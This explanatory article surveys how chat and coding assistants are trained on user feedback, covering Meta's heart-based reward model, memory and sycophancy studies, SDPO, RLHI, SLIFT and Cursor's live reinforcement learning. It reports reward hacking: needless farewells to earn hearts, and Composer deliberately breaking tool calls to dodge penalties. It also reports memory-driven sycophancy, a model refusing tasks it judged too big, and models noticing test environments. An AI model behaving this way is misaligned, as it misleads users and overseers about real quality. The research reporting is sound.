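Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply and add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* uses hearts as a training signal partly because users who gave them more often tended to keep using the chatbot. New users who hearted a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis controlled for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

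The team trained a reward model called P[Love] on one million examples. Each contained a reply, up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the team raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. The labels are crude because a terrible reply and a good one that got no reaction are both labeled 0.

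Training without paired answers reduced accuracy only slightly. In a side experiment with public data, the team discarded one answer from every pair, and the resulting reward model was 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on full pairs. P[Love] itself usually identified which replies had received hearts, but it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

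P[Love] was also good at predicting how a new version of the chatbot would do. Across ten earlier versions, the average score on the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured in live tests. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the result doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts once a model is trained to raise it.

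The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated four answers, and the team trained it on the one with the highest reward, using a KL penalty to limit drift. The team combined rewards for helpfulness, safety and P[Love], each with its own set of prompts. Helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while P[Love] had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

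| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts in the live test | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, but it means 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

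The team reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the most heart-driven version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, if the average gap is typical. That is a noticeable loss of helpfulness in exchange for 280 extra hearts per million replies.

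The version with the highest weight on hearts also started saying goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. P[Love] learned this correlation, and the model learned to produce farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In one example, the chatbot replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, it said goodbye after each of several gibberish messages. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

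Reflection AI had almost the opposite problem. Beam learned to ask unnecessary follow-up questions after training on tasks where it had to question a simulated user. The company added penalties for these questions and for withholding an answer, and weighted each penalty based on how accurately it matched human labels. Meta's team suggests, but didn't test, a different remedy, which is to count the love reward only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. The model would then get a reward for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

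### Why hearts worked against proper refusals

Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the assistant was right to refuse. P[Love] therefore gave some proper refusals low scores, and training on those scores would encourage the model to comply with requests it should refuse. Meta tried to remove such cases from the training data with a small safety classifier, but the bias hardly shrank. In WildReward, by contrast, correcting 572 labels had a much larger effect, possibly because those labels came from explicit complaints, which researchers can find and change. In Meta's data, a refusal counts against the model whenever the user does nothing.

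The team left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them, which mostly worked. Safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% with the lower weight on P[Love] and to 12.7% with the higher one, while false refusals fell slightly. But the safety reward applied to a special set of hostile prompts, and P[Love] to prompts from ordinary users. P[Love], which gave refusals low scores, may therefore have been the only reward applied to an ordinary request that deserved a refusal. The team also tested only three weights, too few to show how well the safety reward would protect against violations if a company gave P[Love] even more weight.

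### Whose preferences the model learns

A single reward model averages over users who disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a long one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this split by scoring the short answer 0.41 higher, which is wrong for the 40% who prefer the long answer. Training then amplifies the majority's preference. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model that maximizes the penalized objective gives the short answer 98% of the time.

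Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, with such contradictions, DPO can leave the minority's answer more likely if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. In this example, the reference model would have to favour the long answer by about 58 to 1. KTO, with equal weights, always shifts the model towards the majority's choice. That is an advantage if the other 40% clicked carelessly, but not if they like long answers.

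The result also depends on whom the developer asks. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them, and in 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether three datasets of human preferences reward it. In all three, people chose the answer that agreed more with the user in a larger share of comparisons than the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

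For invalid claims about morals or relationships, though, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The prompts and instructions also differed, so the gap may not be due only to who made the choices. Still, a developer who trains on choices from an open website could get a noticeably more flattering assistant than one who recruits annotators deliberately.

The alternative to a single reward model is one that also takes information $z$ about the user:

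$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid z) - r(B \mid z)\big)$$

Now the short answer can score higher for one person and the long answer for another. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, a method that uses a short text as $z$. One model summarizes a user's past conversations, and the reward model uses the summary to predict which of two answers the user prefers. Training alternates between the two models. The summarizer is rewarded when its summary improves the prediction, so it learns to write "clear preference for cats" rather than general remarks about pets. The table shows the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

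| Test | One model for everyone | Past conversations in full | PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets: artificial users who like cats or dogs | 44.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Pets: new users who like birds or rabbits | 49.5% | 72.5% | 93.7% |
| UltraFeedback: two artificial types of user | 58.1% | 59.6% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback: four artificial types of user | 53.5% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| PRISM: real users, new conversation | 59.8% | 60.1% | 62.9% |

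The reported improvement of 11–77% comes from the artificial users. Pets is almost designed to make a single reward model fail, because half of its users want the opposite of what the other half want. PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, is the more relevant test. The reward model had to predict a person's choices in a sixth conversation from the previous five. PLUS gained 3 points on PRISM and did poorly on people who were not in its training data. Real people's preferences are less clear-cut than those of the artificial users, and five conversations don't reveal much about a person.

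Nam, Wan and colleagues also put the summaries into GPT-4o's prompt, without changing its weights. For 308 new users, the personalized answers beat the ordinary ones 72% of the time, as judged by another reward model that used the participants' survey responses about their preferences. The users did not see the answers themselves. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a similar method that infers a written persona from a user's earlier choices, and reports that this made an AI judge 4.4% more accurate on Chatbot Arena.

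As with stored memory, the product can show the user a written summary, and Nam, Wan and colleagues suggest letting people edit it or remove details. That would help correct a wrong summary, but even an accurate one can make a model agree with the user too easily. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The GPT-4o experiment also gave a model a description of the user, and a judge that checks whether an answer suits the user's stated tastes may well miss this excessive agreement.

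## Learning from criticism in words

Suppose an assistant drafts an email inviting a client to lunch, and the user clicks thumbs-down. The click doesn't show whether the draft was too long, too stiff, or got the client's name wrong. If the user types "too formal, and her name is Marta", the assistant can tell what was wrong and what a better draft would contain. Dong and colleagues, who trained a model on programmers' edits, give this as a reason to look beyond reward scores, which show that an answer is worse but not how to correct it.

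The message doesn't specify how broadly each correction applies. The correction about the name applies to every email to Marta, but the complaint about tone may apply to emails to Marta, emails to all clients, or only lunch invitations.

A critique loop uses criticism in words from a user, a paid reviewer or a model to improve an answer. The system can then store the lesson as text or train it into the model's weights.

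### Corrections kept as text

ChatGPT keeps saved memories, which are things the user has asked it to remember, and since April 2025 it has also used insights from past conversations, which OpenAI calls chat history. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, but details from past chats can change over time, so OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember, such as a nut allergy.

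A guide from AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party site, describes a further change called Dreaming, which began rolling out in June 2026. ChatGPT now uses past conversations to write a profile of the user in the background, and revises it over time. Users can read and correct a summary of this profile, or mark a subject with "Don't mention this again". The controls vary by account. This profile takes less work from the user than a list of saved facts, but makes it harder to trace a wrong statement to the remark that caused it.

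To remove something fully from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from. Deleting only the chat leaves the memory in place, and turning saved memories off deletes nothing. Turning off Memory altogether also leaves past chats intact, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

Coding assistants often keep corrections in rule files, text files stored in a project's folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session. If the assistant repeatedly runs the wrong test command, a programmer can add a line to the file to correct it. Anyone on the team can read that line, argue about it or delete it. The person who writes a rule also decides how widely it applies, which a model would otherwise have to guess. Cursor, an AI code editor, for example, lets programmers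 limit a rule to files whose names match a pattern.

An assistant can write such lessons itself. In Reflexion, a research method from 2023, a model that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. This works best when the next task resembles the last one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored feedback also helps with new requests. It used MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a model plays the users and writes their feedback. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, scored 49.2 with no history. With the five most similar past sessions in its context, it scored 48.8 or 49.0, depending on the search method. Four dedicated memory systems lowered the score to between 43.0 and 47.5.

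These results come from a team proposing a rival method based on training. The test also provides little evidence about a user's own stable preferences, where memory has the clearest advantage. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that accumulating old corrections makes an assistant better in general.

### When memory makes answers worse

A user's belief stored in memory can distort an answer that should not depend on the user. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, calls this memory-induced sycophancy. For example, if the memory about a user includes "thinks antibiotics cure flu", the assistant might later soften its answer to a medical question to fit that belief.

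In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects sycophancy, using artificial conversations in which users express plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. They combined three memory systems with five families of models. Memory increased sycophancy in every condition, by up to 40% compared with models that had the conversation in their context.

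The main cause seems to be that the software, when extracting memories, saves short snippets of what the user said and drops the context that corrected them. In the flu example, the assistant may have explained at length that antibiotics don't work on viruses, but the saved memory contains only the user's mistake. Bensal and colleagues propose three small changes to a memory system. These changes substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

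Accurate memories can also cause errors. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the stored facts were true and came from ordinary use, yet the average rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between about 37.5% and 44.9% with it. Memories also affected unrelated tasks and the details agents entered when using tools. For example, an agent might order vegetarian food for a visiting colleague because its user is vegetarian. The search finds memories that resemble the request, and the agent has no reliable way to reject those that shouldn't apply.

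Products often give the model its memories as one flat list. Grouping them by subject may be a simple, partial remedy for this leakage. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that, in experiments on seven models, this grouping reduced the leakage and kept the useful personalization.

Grouping doesn't help with a memory that is no longer true. For example, an assistant may recommend restaurants in Leeds to a user who has moved to Lisbon. *STALE* (2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such cases and a memory design that explicitly decides whether an entry is out of date and, if so, archives it. The paper also acknowledges that an assistant could wrongly decide a preference has expired and overrule the user. Most of these tests use cases written to provoke failures, so they show that the failures happen but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

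### Training on the user's next message

A developer can instead train the model on a correction. In March 2026, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method that needs no rating, reward model or rewritten answer. It relies on the fact that models are often good at fixing an answer once they have read the complaint.

In the paper's example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." SDPO turns that objection into a training signal.

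1. The software records the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer.
2. It adds the objection to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
3. The model reads the expanded prompt and calculates new probabilities for the same tokens. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The software compares the two probabilities for each token.

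Write $p_i$ for the probability that the model first gave to token $i$ of its answer, and $q_i$ for the probability it gives the same token after reading the objection. The signal for that token is

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 70% to 90% and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 60% to 5%. The signals are about 0.25 and −2.5. Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, even without the objection in the prompt. The next time somebody asks for YES or NO, the model should be more likely to stop after one word.

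Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another. Here the model with the objection in its prompt teaches the same model without it. Write $P_i$ for the probabilities that the model gives to every possible token at position $i$ without the objection, and $Q_i$ for those it gives with the objection. The loss adds up the distance between the two over the whole answer,

$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i),$$

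and $Q_i$, which comes from the teacher, stays fixed during each update. On average, this gives the same update as using $A_i$ as the advantage in reinforcement learning. A rating gives one number for the whole answer, while SDPO gives one for every token. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, for instance, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals.

The researchers also argue that, under idealized assumptions, SDPO implicitly maximizes $r(x,y)$, the user's hidden satisfaction with answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They assume that the user picks a reply according to how rewarding it is and that the model draws statistically optimal inferences from the reply. The average signal is then $r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$. The argument is weaker than it looks because $Z(x,y)$ depends on the answer, whereas the $Z(x)$ in DPO is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels.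 An answer with higher satisfaction therefore doesn't necessarily get a higher signal, so the case for SDPO has to rest on experiments.

For the main experiment, the researchers used 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that others had selected for signs of feedback. These gave about 50,000 examples, each pairing an answer with the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models being trained learned from complaints about other models' mistakes.

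Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to 805 instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, or about six more prompts. Its scores on creative writing, difficult prompts and general knowledge also rose slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding prompts. Most scores for the two versions of Olmo3 tested changed by no more than a point or two.

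Copying the logged answers does not explain the gains, since ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Choosing conversations that contained feedback did help. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7% on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points on the maths and coding prompts.

SDPO looked much stronger at adapting to one person. In one test, a simulated user wanted short, casual answers that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

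But unlike real people, the simulated users had a fixed taste and commented on it after every answer. The judge was also instructed to consider only style and ignore factual correctness, so these tests can't show whether the answers became less accurate as they became more agreeable. The researchers acknowledge that SDPO cannot distinguish a well-meaning correction from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

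### Meta's rewrites and personas

In the first of two versions of Meta's method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a model rewrites an answer using the user's complaint, and training favours the rewrite over the original. Jin and colleagues found that such feedback is common in long conversations, where users tried again and gave feedback in 83% of their messages after the fifth turn.

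The second version covers requests that nobody commented on. A model summarizes the user's past conversations as a persona, such as someone who likes answers with statistics. The model in training writes 64 answers to each request. A reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst answers become a pair for DPO. Both versions also put the persona in the prompt during training.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each answer with ChatGPT's original answer. The first three columns of results below show how often Llama won these comparisons with no persona in the prompt. The last column shows its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which isn't personalized to any user.

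| Training | Personalization | Following instructions | Overall | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers, without the complaint | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without a persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with a persona | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 77.9% |

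Generating new answers and training on the good ones, without any information from the user, raised the overall score by almost 14 points, and using the user's complaint added another 6. On AlpacaEval the complaint added almost nothing, which makes sense because one person's objection is most useful for serving people with similar needs. Adding the persona to the prompt at test time improved personalization further, to about 62% for both versions, but made the model slightly worse at following instructions.

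Jin and colleagues report that rewriting gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with the filter that discards poor rewrites, but only 2.5 without it. Users' comments are noisy, and the study's design may have added more noise. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. A user's complaint that ChatGPT left out dates may therefore follow a Llama answer that includes them.

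Variety among users also helped, as training on 1,268 people with a few conversations each worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. In a human study, ten participants preferred the two RLHI versions to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They were judging on behalf of WildChat users they had never met, so the study supports the AI judge's assessment but doesn't show that those users would have been happier with the RLHI versions.

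### How widely a correction should apply

SDPO and the rewriting version of RLHI both use a complaint as a whole, even if it contains a correction, a personal wish and a new request. Before training, Li and colleagues' system, SLIFT, has the model split each message into separate points and give each point one of three labels, based on the original task.

- **Fix** means that every fully correct answer to the task has to satisfy the point, as with a factual error or a length limit that the model ignored.
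- **Spec** means that the point is compatible with the task but a correct answer could do without it, such as a request to explain something with a kitchen analogy.
- **Null** means that the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, for example because the user has moved on to asking for a poem.

In the bread example, "use metric units" is a Spec if the user only asked for a recipe, because a recipe in cups is still correct. If the user originally asked for grams, the same feedback is a Fix. The label depends on the original request, not on how firmly the user complains afterwards.

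Real feedback contains few points that should change the model for everyone. Li and colleagues took 15,000 examples from the feedback data that Peng and colleagues had extracted from WildChat. Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Null.

SLIFT trains two LoRA adapters, the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns the Fixes with a form of SDPO in which the teacher sees only the Fixes in the user's message. A second KL term keeps this adapter close to the original model. The Specialist learns from the Specs to recognize when an answer needs further changes. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with brief instructions. After APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once.

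For example, a user asked for an email to their manager about a dashboard. The Generalist's draft already covered every request. The Specialist suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could scan the email, and the judge preferred the revised version. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Specialist changed fewer than 20% of the answers on each benchmark.

The comparison with SDPO is less favorable to the earlier method. The table combines both papers' results for Qwen3-8B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

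| Experiment | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* | None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 62.5 |
| | SDPO, selected chats | 51.9 | 85.0 | 63.3 |
| | SDPO, random chats | 50.7 | 84.5 | 62.4 |
| Li and colleagues | None | 44.5 | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| | SDPO | 41.8 | 79.8 | 60.5 |
| | SLIFT | 47.7 | 86.4 | 62.2 |

When Li and colleagues trained the model with SDPO, it got worse on all three tests, and on a fourth that used Peng and colleagues' reward model. The same happened with Ministral 3, an open model with 14 billion weights. Li and colleagues used different conversations and trained an adapter with the original learning rate, so this isn't a clean replication. Researchers also have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own. Still, SDPO's original gains on Qwen3-8B were small, and they evidently depend on details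 that a developer would need to get right.

When both Fixes and Specs were sent through the Generalist, Qwen3-8B scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval and 82.9 on IFEval, almost exactly the same as before training. Treating personal refinements as general rules removed nearly all the benefit of learning from feedback.

The sorting is imperfect. A separate model checked 500 Fixes sampled from the real conversations and agreed with 84.4% of the labels. About one in six may therefore have been a user's passing wish or no usable feedback at all, and SLIFT would have taught the model to treat these as requirements.

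Real feedback was also much poorer than simulated feedback. A model judged 97.0% of the simulated first feedback messages in MemoryBench to be relevant, supported by the answer, specific and actionable, compared with 50.4% of those from real users. Adjusting for task type barely narrowed the gap. SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's MemoryBench average from 49.2 to 55.9, but developers shouldn't expect as large a gain from real users' feedback.

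SLIFT also has no information about who is asking. The Specialist is instructed not to assume preferences that aren't evident in the request or the answer, so it can learn that busy managers like short emails but not that a particular manager hates bullet points. Personal preferences like that still belong in memory.

### Criticism written by models

Users criticize only a small part of what an assistant writes, and few check it against a list of principles, but models can do both at scale. Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known early example. A model answered harmful requests, criticized its own answers using principles from a written list, and revised them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles, and Anthropic used those choices to train a reward model for harmlessness.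 People wrote the principles but no longer had to label every harmful answer.

Critic models review outputs in place of people. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, learned to find mistakes in code, partly from bugs that people had inserted on purpose. It found more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it made fewer false reports than the critic alone. SLIFT's Specialist, a recent related model, checks only whether an answer needs a particular kind of refinement.

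The difficulty is that a model reviewing its own work may spoil answers that were right. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right before the review, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it ruins. The share of right answers afterwards is

$$p + (1-p)f - ph,$$

so the review helps only if $f/h$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the review repairs a quarter of the wrong ones and ruins a tenth of the right ones. It adds 5 right answers and loses 8, leaving 77. A model that is right 95% of the time would have to repair wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it ruins right ones. Paradoxically, then, self-review can be riskier for a better model.

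Self-critique works best when checking an answer is easier than writing it. A model can detect that its summary runs to 300 words when the user asked for 100, or that a reply breaks a rule on a written list. Self-critique works poorly when the mistake comes from missing or incorrect knowledge. A model that wrongly dates a treaty to 1848 will probably miss the error when it checks its answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that models often became less accurate after reviewing their own reasoning without being told whether their answers were right.

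If outside evidence is available, such as a program that runs the code and shows which answers fail, the model can leave the other answers alone. In the example above, $h$ drops to zero and the score rises to 85. The evidence can also arrive after the model has acted. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) extends the idea behind SDPO to agents that take many steps. In one case, an agent invented a customer's details and used them in a database search, which returned only "user not found". That message doesn't identify the mistake, so the method uses later events to write a short piece of feedback for each step. The model then scores its original actions again with the feedback in view. Across three benchmarks, this matched or beat GRPO with one-eighth as many practice runs.

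A critic also has to learn when to leave an answer alone. When Li and colleagues trained the Specialist only on cases that needed a change, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 86.4 to 72.2, ten points below the untrained model. The Specialist kept trying to improve answers that already followed the instructions, and changed them so that they no longer did. SLIFT therefore trains on equal numbers of KEEP and APPLY examples. Dong and colleagues faced a similar choice in code completion, where too many examples of staying silent made the model overcautious. With 50,000 examples, they got the best results from one silent example for every ten suggestions.

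The SDPO paper suggests reintroducing written principles in the prompt where the model rereads its answer. The model could then weigh a user's complaint against those principles before learning from it, so a user who objects to a justified refusal might have less influence on the next checkpoint. The paper doesn't test this, and it would still depend on the same model's judgement of whether the complaint or the principle should take priority. Repeated training on such judgements can also amplify the model's errors.

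## Testing and releasing updates trained on live use

A checkpoint trained on users' reactions can be worse than the one it replaces, even if it earns a higher reward. Meta's chatbot, for instance, got more heart reactions from users while annotators found it less helpful. Developers therefore use a release gate, a set of tests an update must pass before it reaches users. They can also release an update in stages, so that a fault the tests missed affects only a few people at first.

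Cursor, which makes the AI code editor of the same name, has published a lot about how it does this. It trains two models on live use. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole coding tasks.

### The path from training to users

Testing usually starts offline, where the updated model works through a fixed set of tasks without any users. Cursor has its own suite, CursorBench, with tasks drawn from its engineers' real sessions, according to *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026). A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, giving Cursor a request paired with a solution that somebody kept.

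These requests are short and vague. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a public benchmark. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The model has to find the cause in the source code and the logs, which also contain unrelated warnings.

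Offline tests miss some faults. Jain warns that an answer can satisfy the grader and still feel worse to the programmer. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment. Its behaviour there may therefore not carry over to real use.

Next, people who know the product try the update. Cursor does this when it adapts its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, to a new model. Heule and Katz describe one model in *Continually improving our agent harness* that began refusing work as its context filled up, saying the task seemed too big. Changes to the prompt reduced the problem. Such a trial only helps if testers' doubts can delay a release, and in OpenAI's 2025 review of GPT-4o they did not.

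The developer then runs an A/B test, giving the update to a small, randomly chosen share of users and comparing their results with everyone else's over the same period. Cursor uses A/B tests to compare versions of the harness. It tracks what it calls the Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's project after a set time. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a pasted error report. Jain says the company looks for several measures to move together rather than relying on one.

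The test has to be large enough to show a real difference. Suppose a share $p$ = 70% of an assistant's answers succeed, and the developer wants to rule out a loss of $d$ = 0.7 percentage points, which is 1% of 70%. If nearly everyone else stays on the old version, the new one needs about

$$n = \frac{6.2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{6.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.007^2} \approx 26{,}600$$

conversations. The factor 6.2 gives an equally good update an 80% chance of passing, and an update that is worse by exactly 0.7 points a 5% chance. A product with a million conversations a day that sends 1% of them to the new version would need more than two and a half days.

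If the comparison goes well, the developer releases the update to everyone and monitors it. Heule and Katz treat any unexplained tool error as a bug, and an alert goes off when the rate of such errors passes a fixed threshold. Other errors are normal, such as trying to read a file that doesn't exist, so the software compares their rate with the usual rate for that tool and model. If a serious fault appears, the developer can roll back the update by restoring an earlier checkpoint.

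### Tab and the decision to suggest nothing

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so the model has to learn when to stay silent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

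$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when $p$ is above 25%. More generally, with a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $b$ for rejection, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The training method needs on-policy data. Write $s$ for the code on the screen, $a$ for what the model does (a particular suggestion or none), $R$ for the reward and $J$ for the average reward. The policy gradient theorem says that

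$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Training can raise the average reward by making each action more or less likely in proportion to its reward, but the average must be taken over actions from the current model $\pi_\theta$. Once training has changed the weights, the existing data come from the previous model. Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint to see how users react to it, and each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Because release is part of training, every hour of testing before a release also delays the next training step.

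In September 2025, Cursor announced that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of the 790 from the new one. The benefit is therefore almost entirely that users are interrupted less often.

RLinf, an outside team, imitated Cursor's method in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). Its modified code editor reports a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes a different edit. The team didn't have enough users to train on, so a language model scored the completions instead. Training raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. This result supports the training method but doesn't check Cursor's results with real programmers.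 RLinf also proposes trying updates first on users who opt in to experiments. These volunteers may be more patient with faults than other users, so a random comparison would still be needed afterward.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar loop for Cursor's Composer model in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. Each cycle takes about five hours.

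Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, but the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on live data removes the need to simulate the user, though the rewards are noisy and each training step needs a large batch. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which lowers the risk of pushing a change in behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the changes are relative, and 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, that share would fall to about 9.7%. Edit persistence and dissatisfied follow-ups also seem close to what the training rewarded, so both would probably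 improve even if the model had found a way to score well without helping users more.

Jackson and colleagues don't say whether each checkpoint goes to a small share of users first. At the traffic assumed in the earlier calculation, about a dozen newer checkpoints would be ready before such a test could rule out a 1% loss. Cursor may have enough traffic to finish the test sooner, but a developer with fewer users would have to accept weaker evidence or release less often.

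Later reports add little about live training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training on written hints about the model's mistakes, much as SDPO trains on users' complaints, but it has no new results from live training. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's own leaderboard, so they aren't independent evidence.

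### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer also learned two reward hacks from live use. It has to call a tool to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the discarded example earned no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

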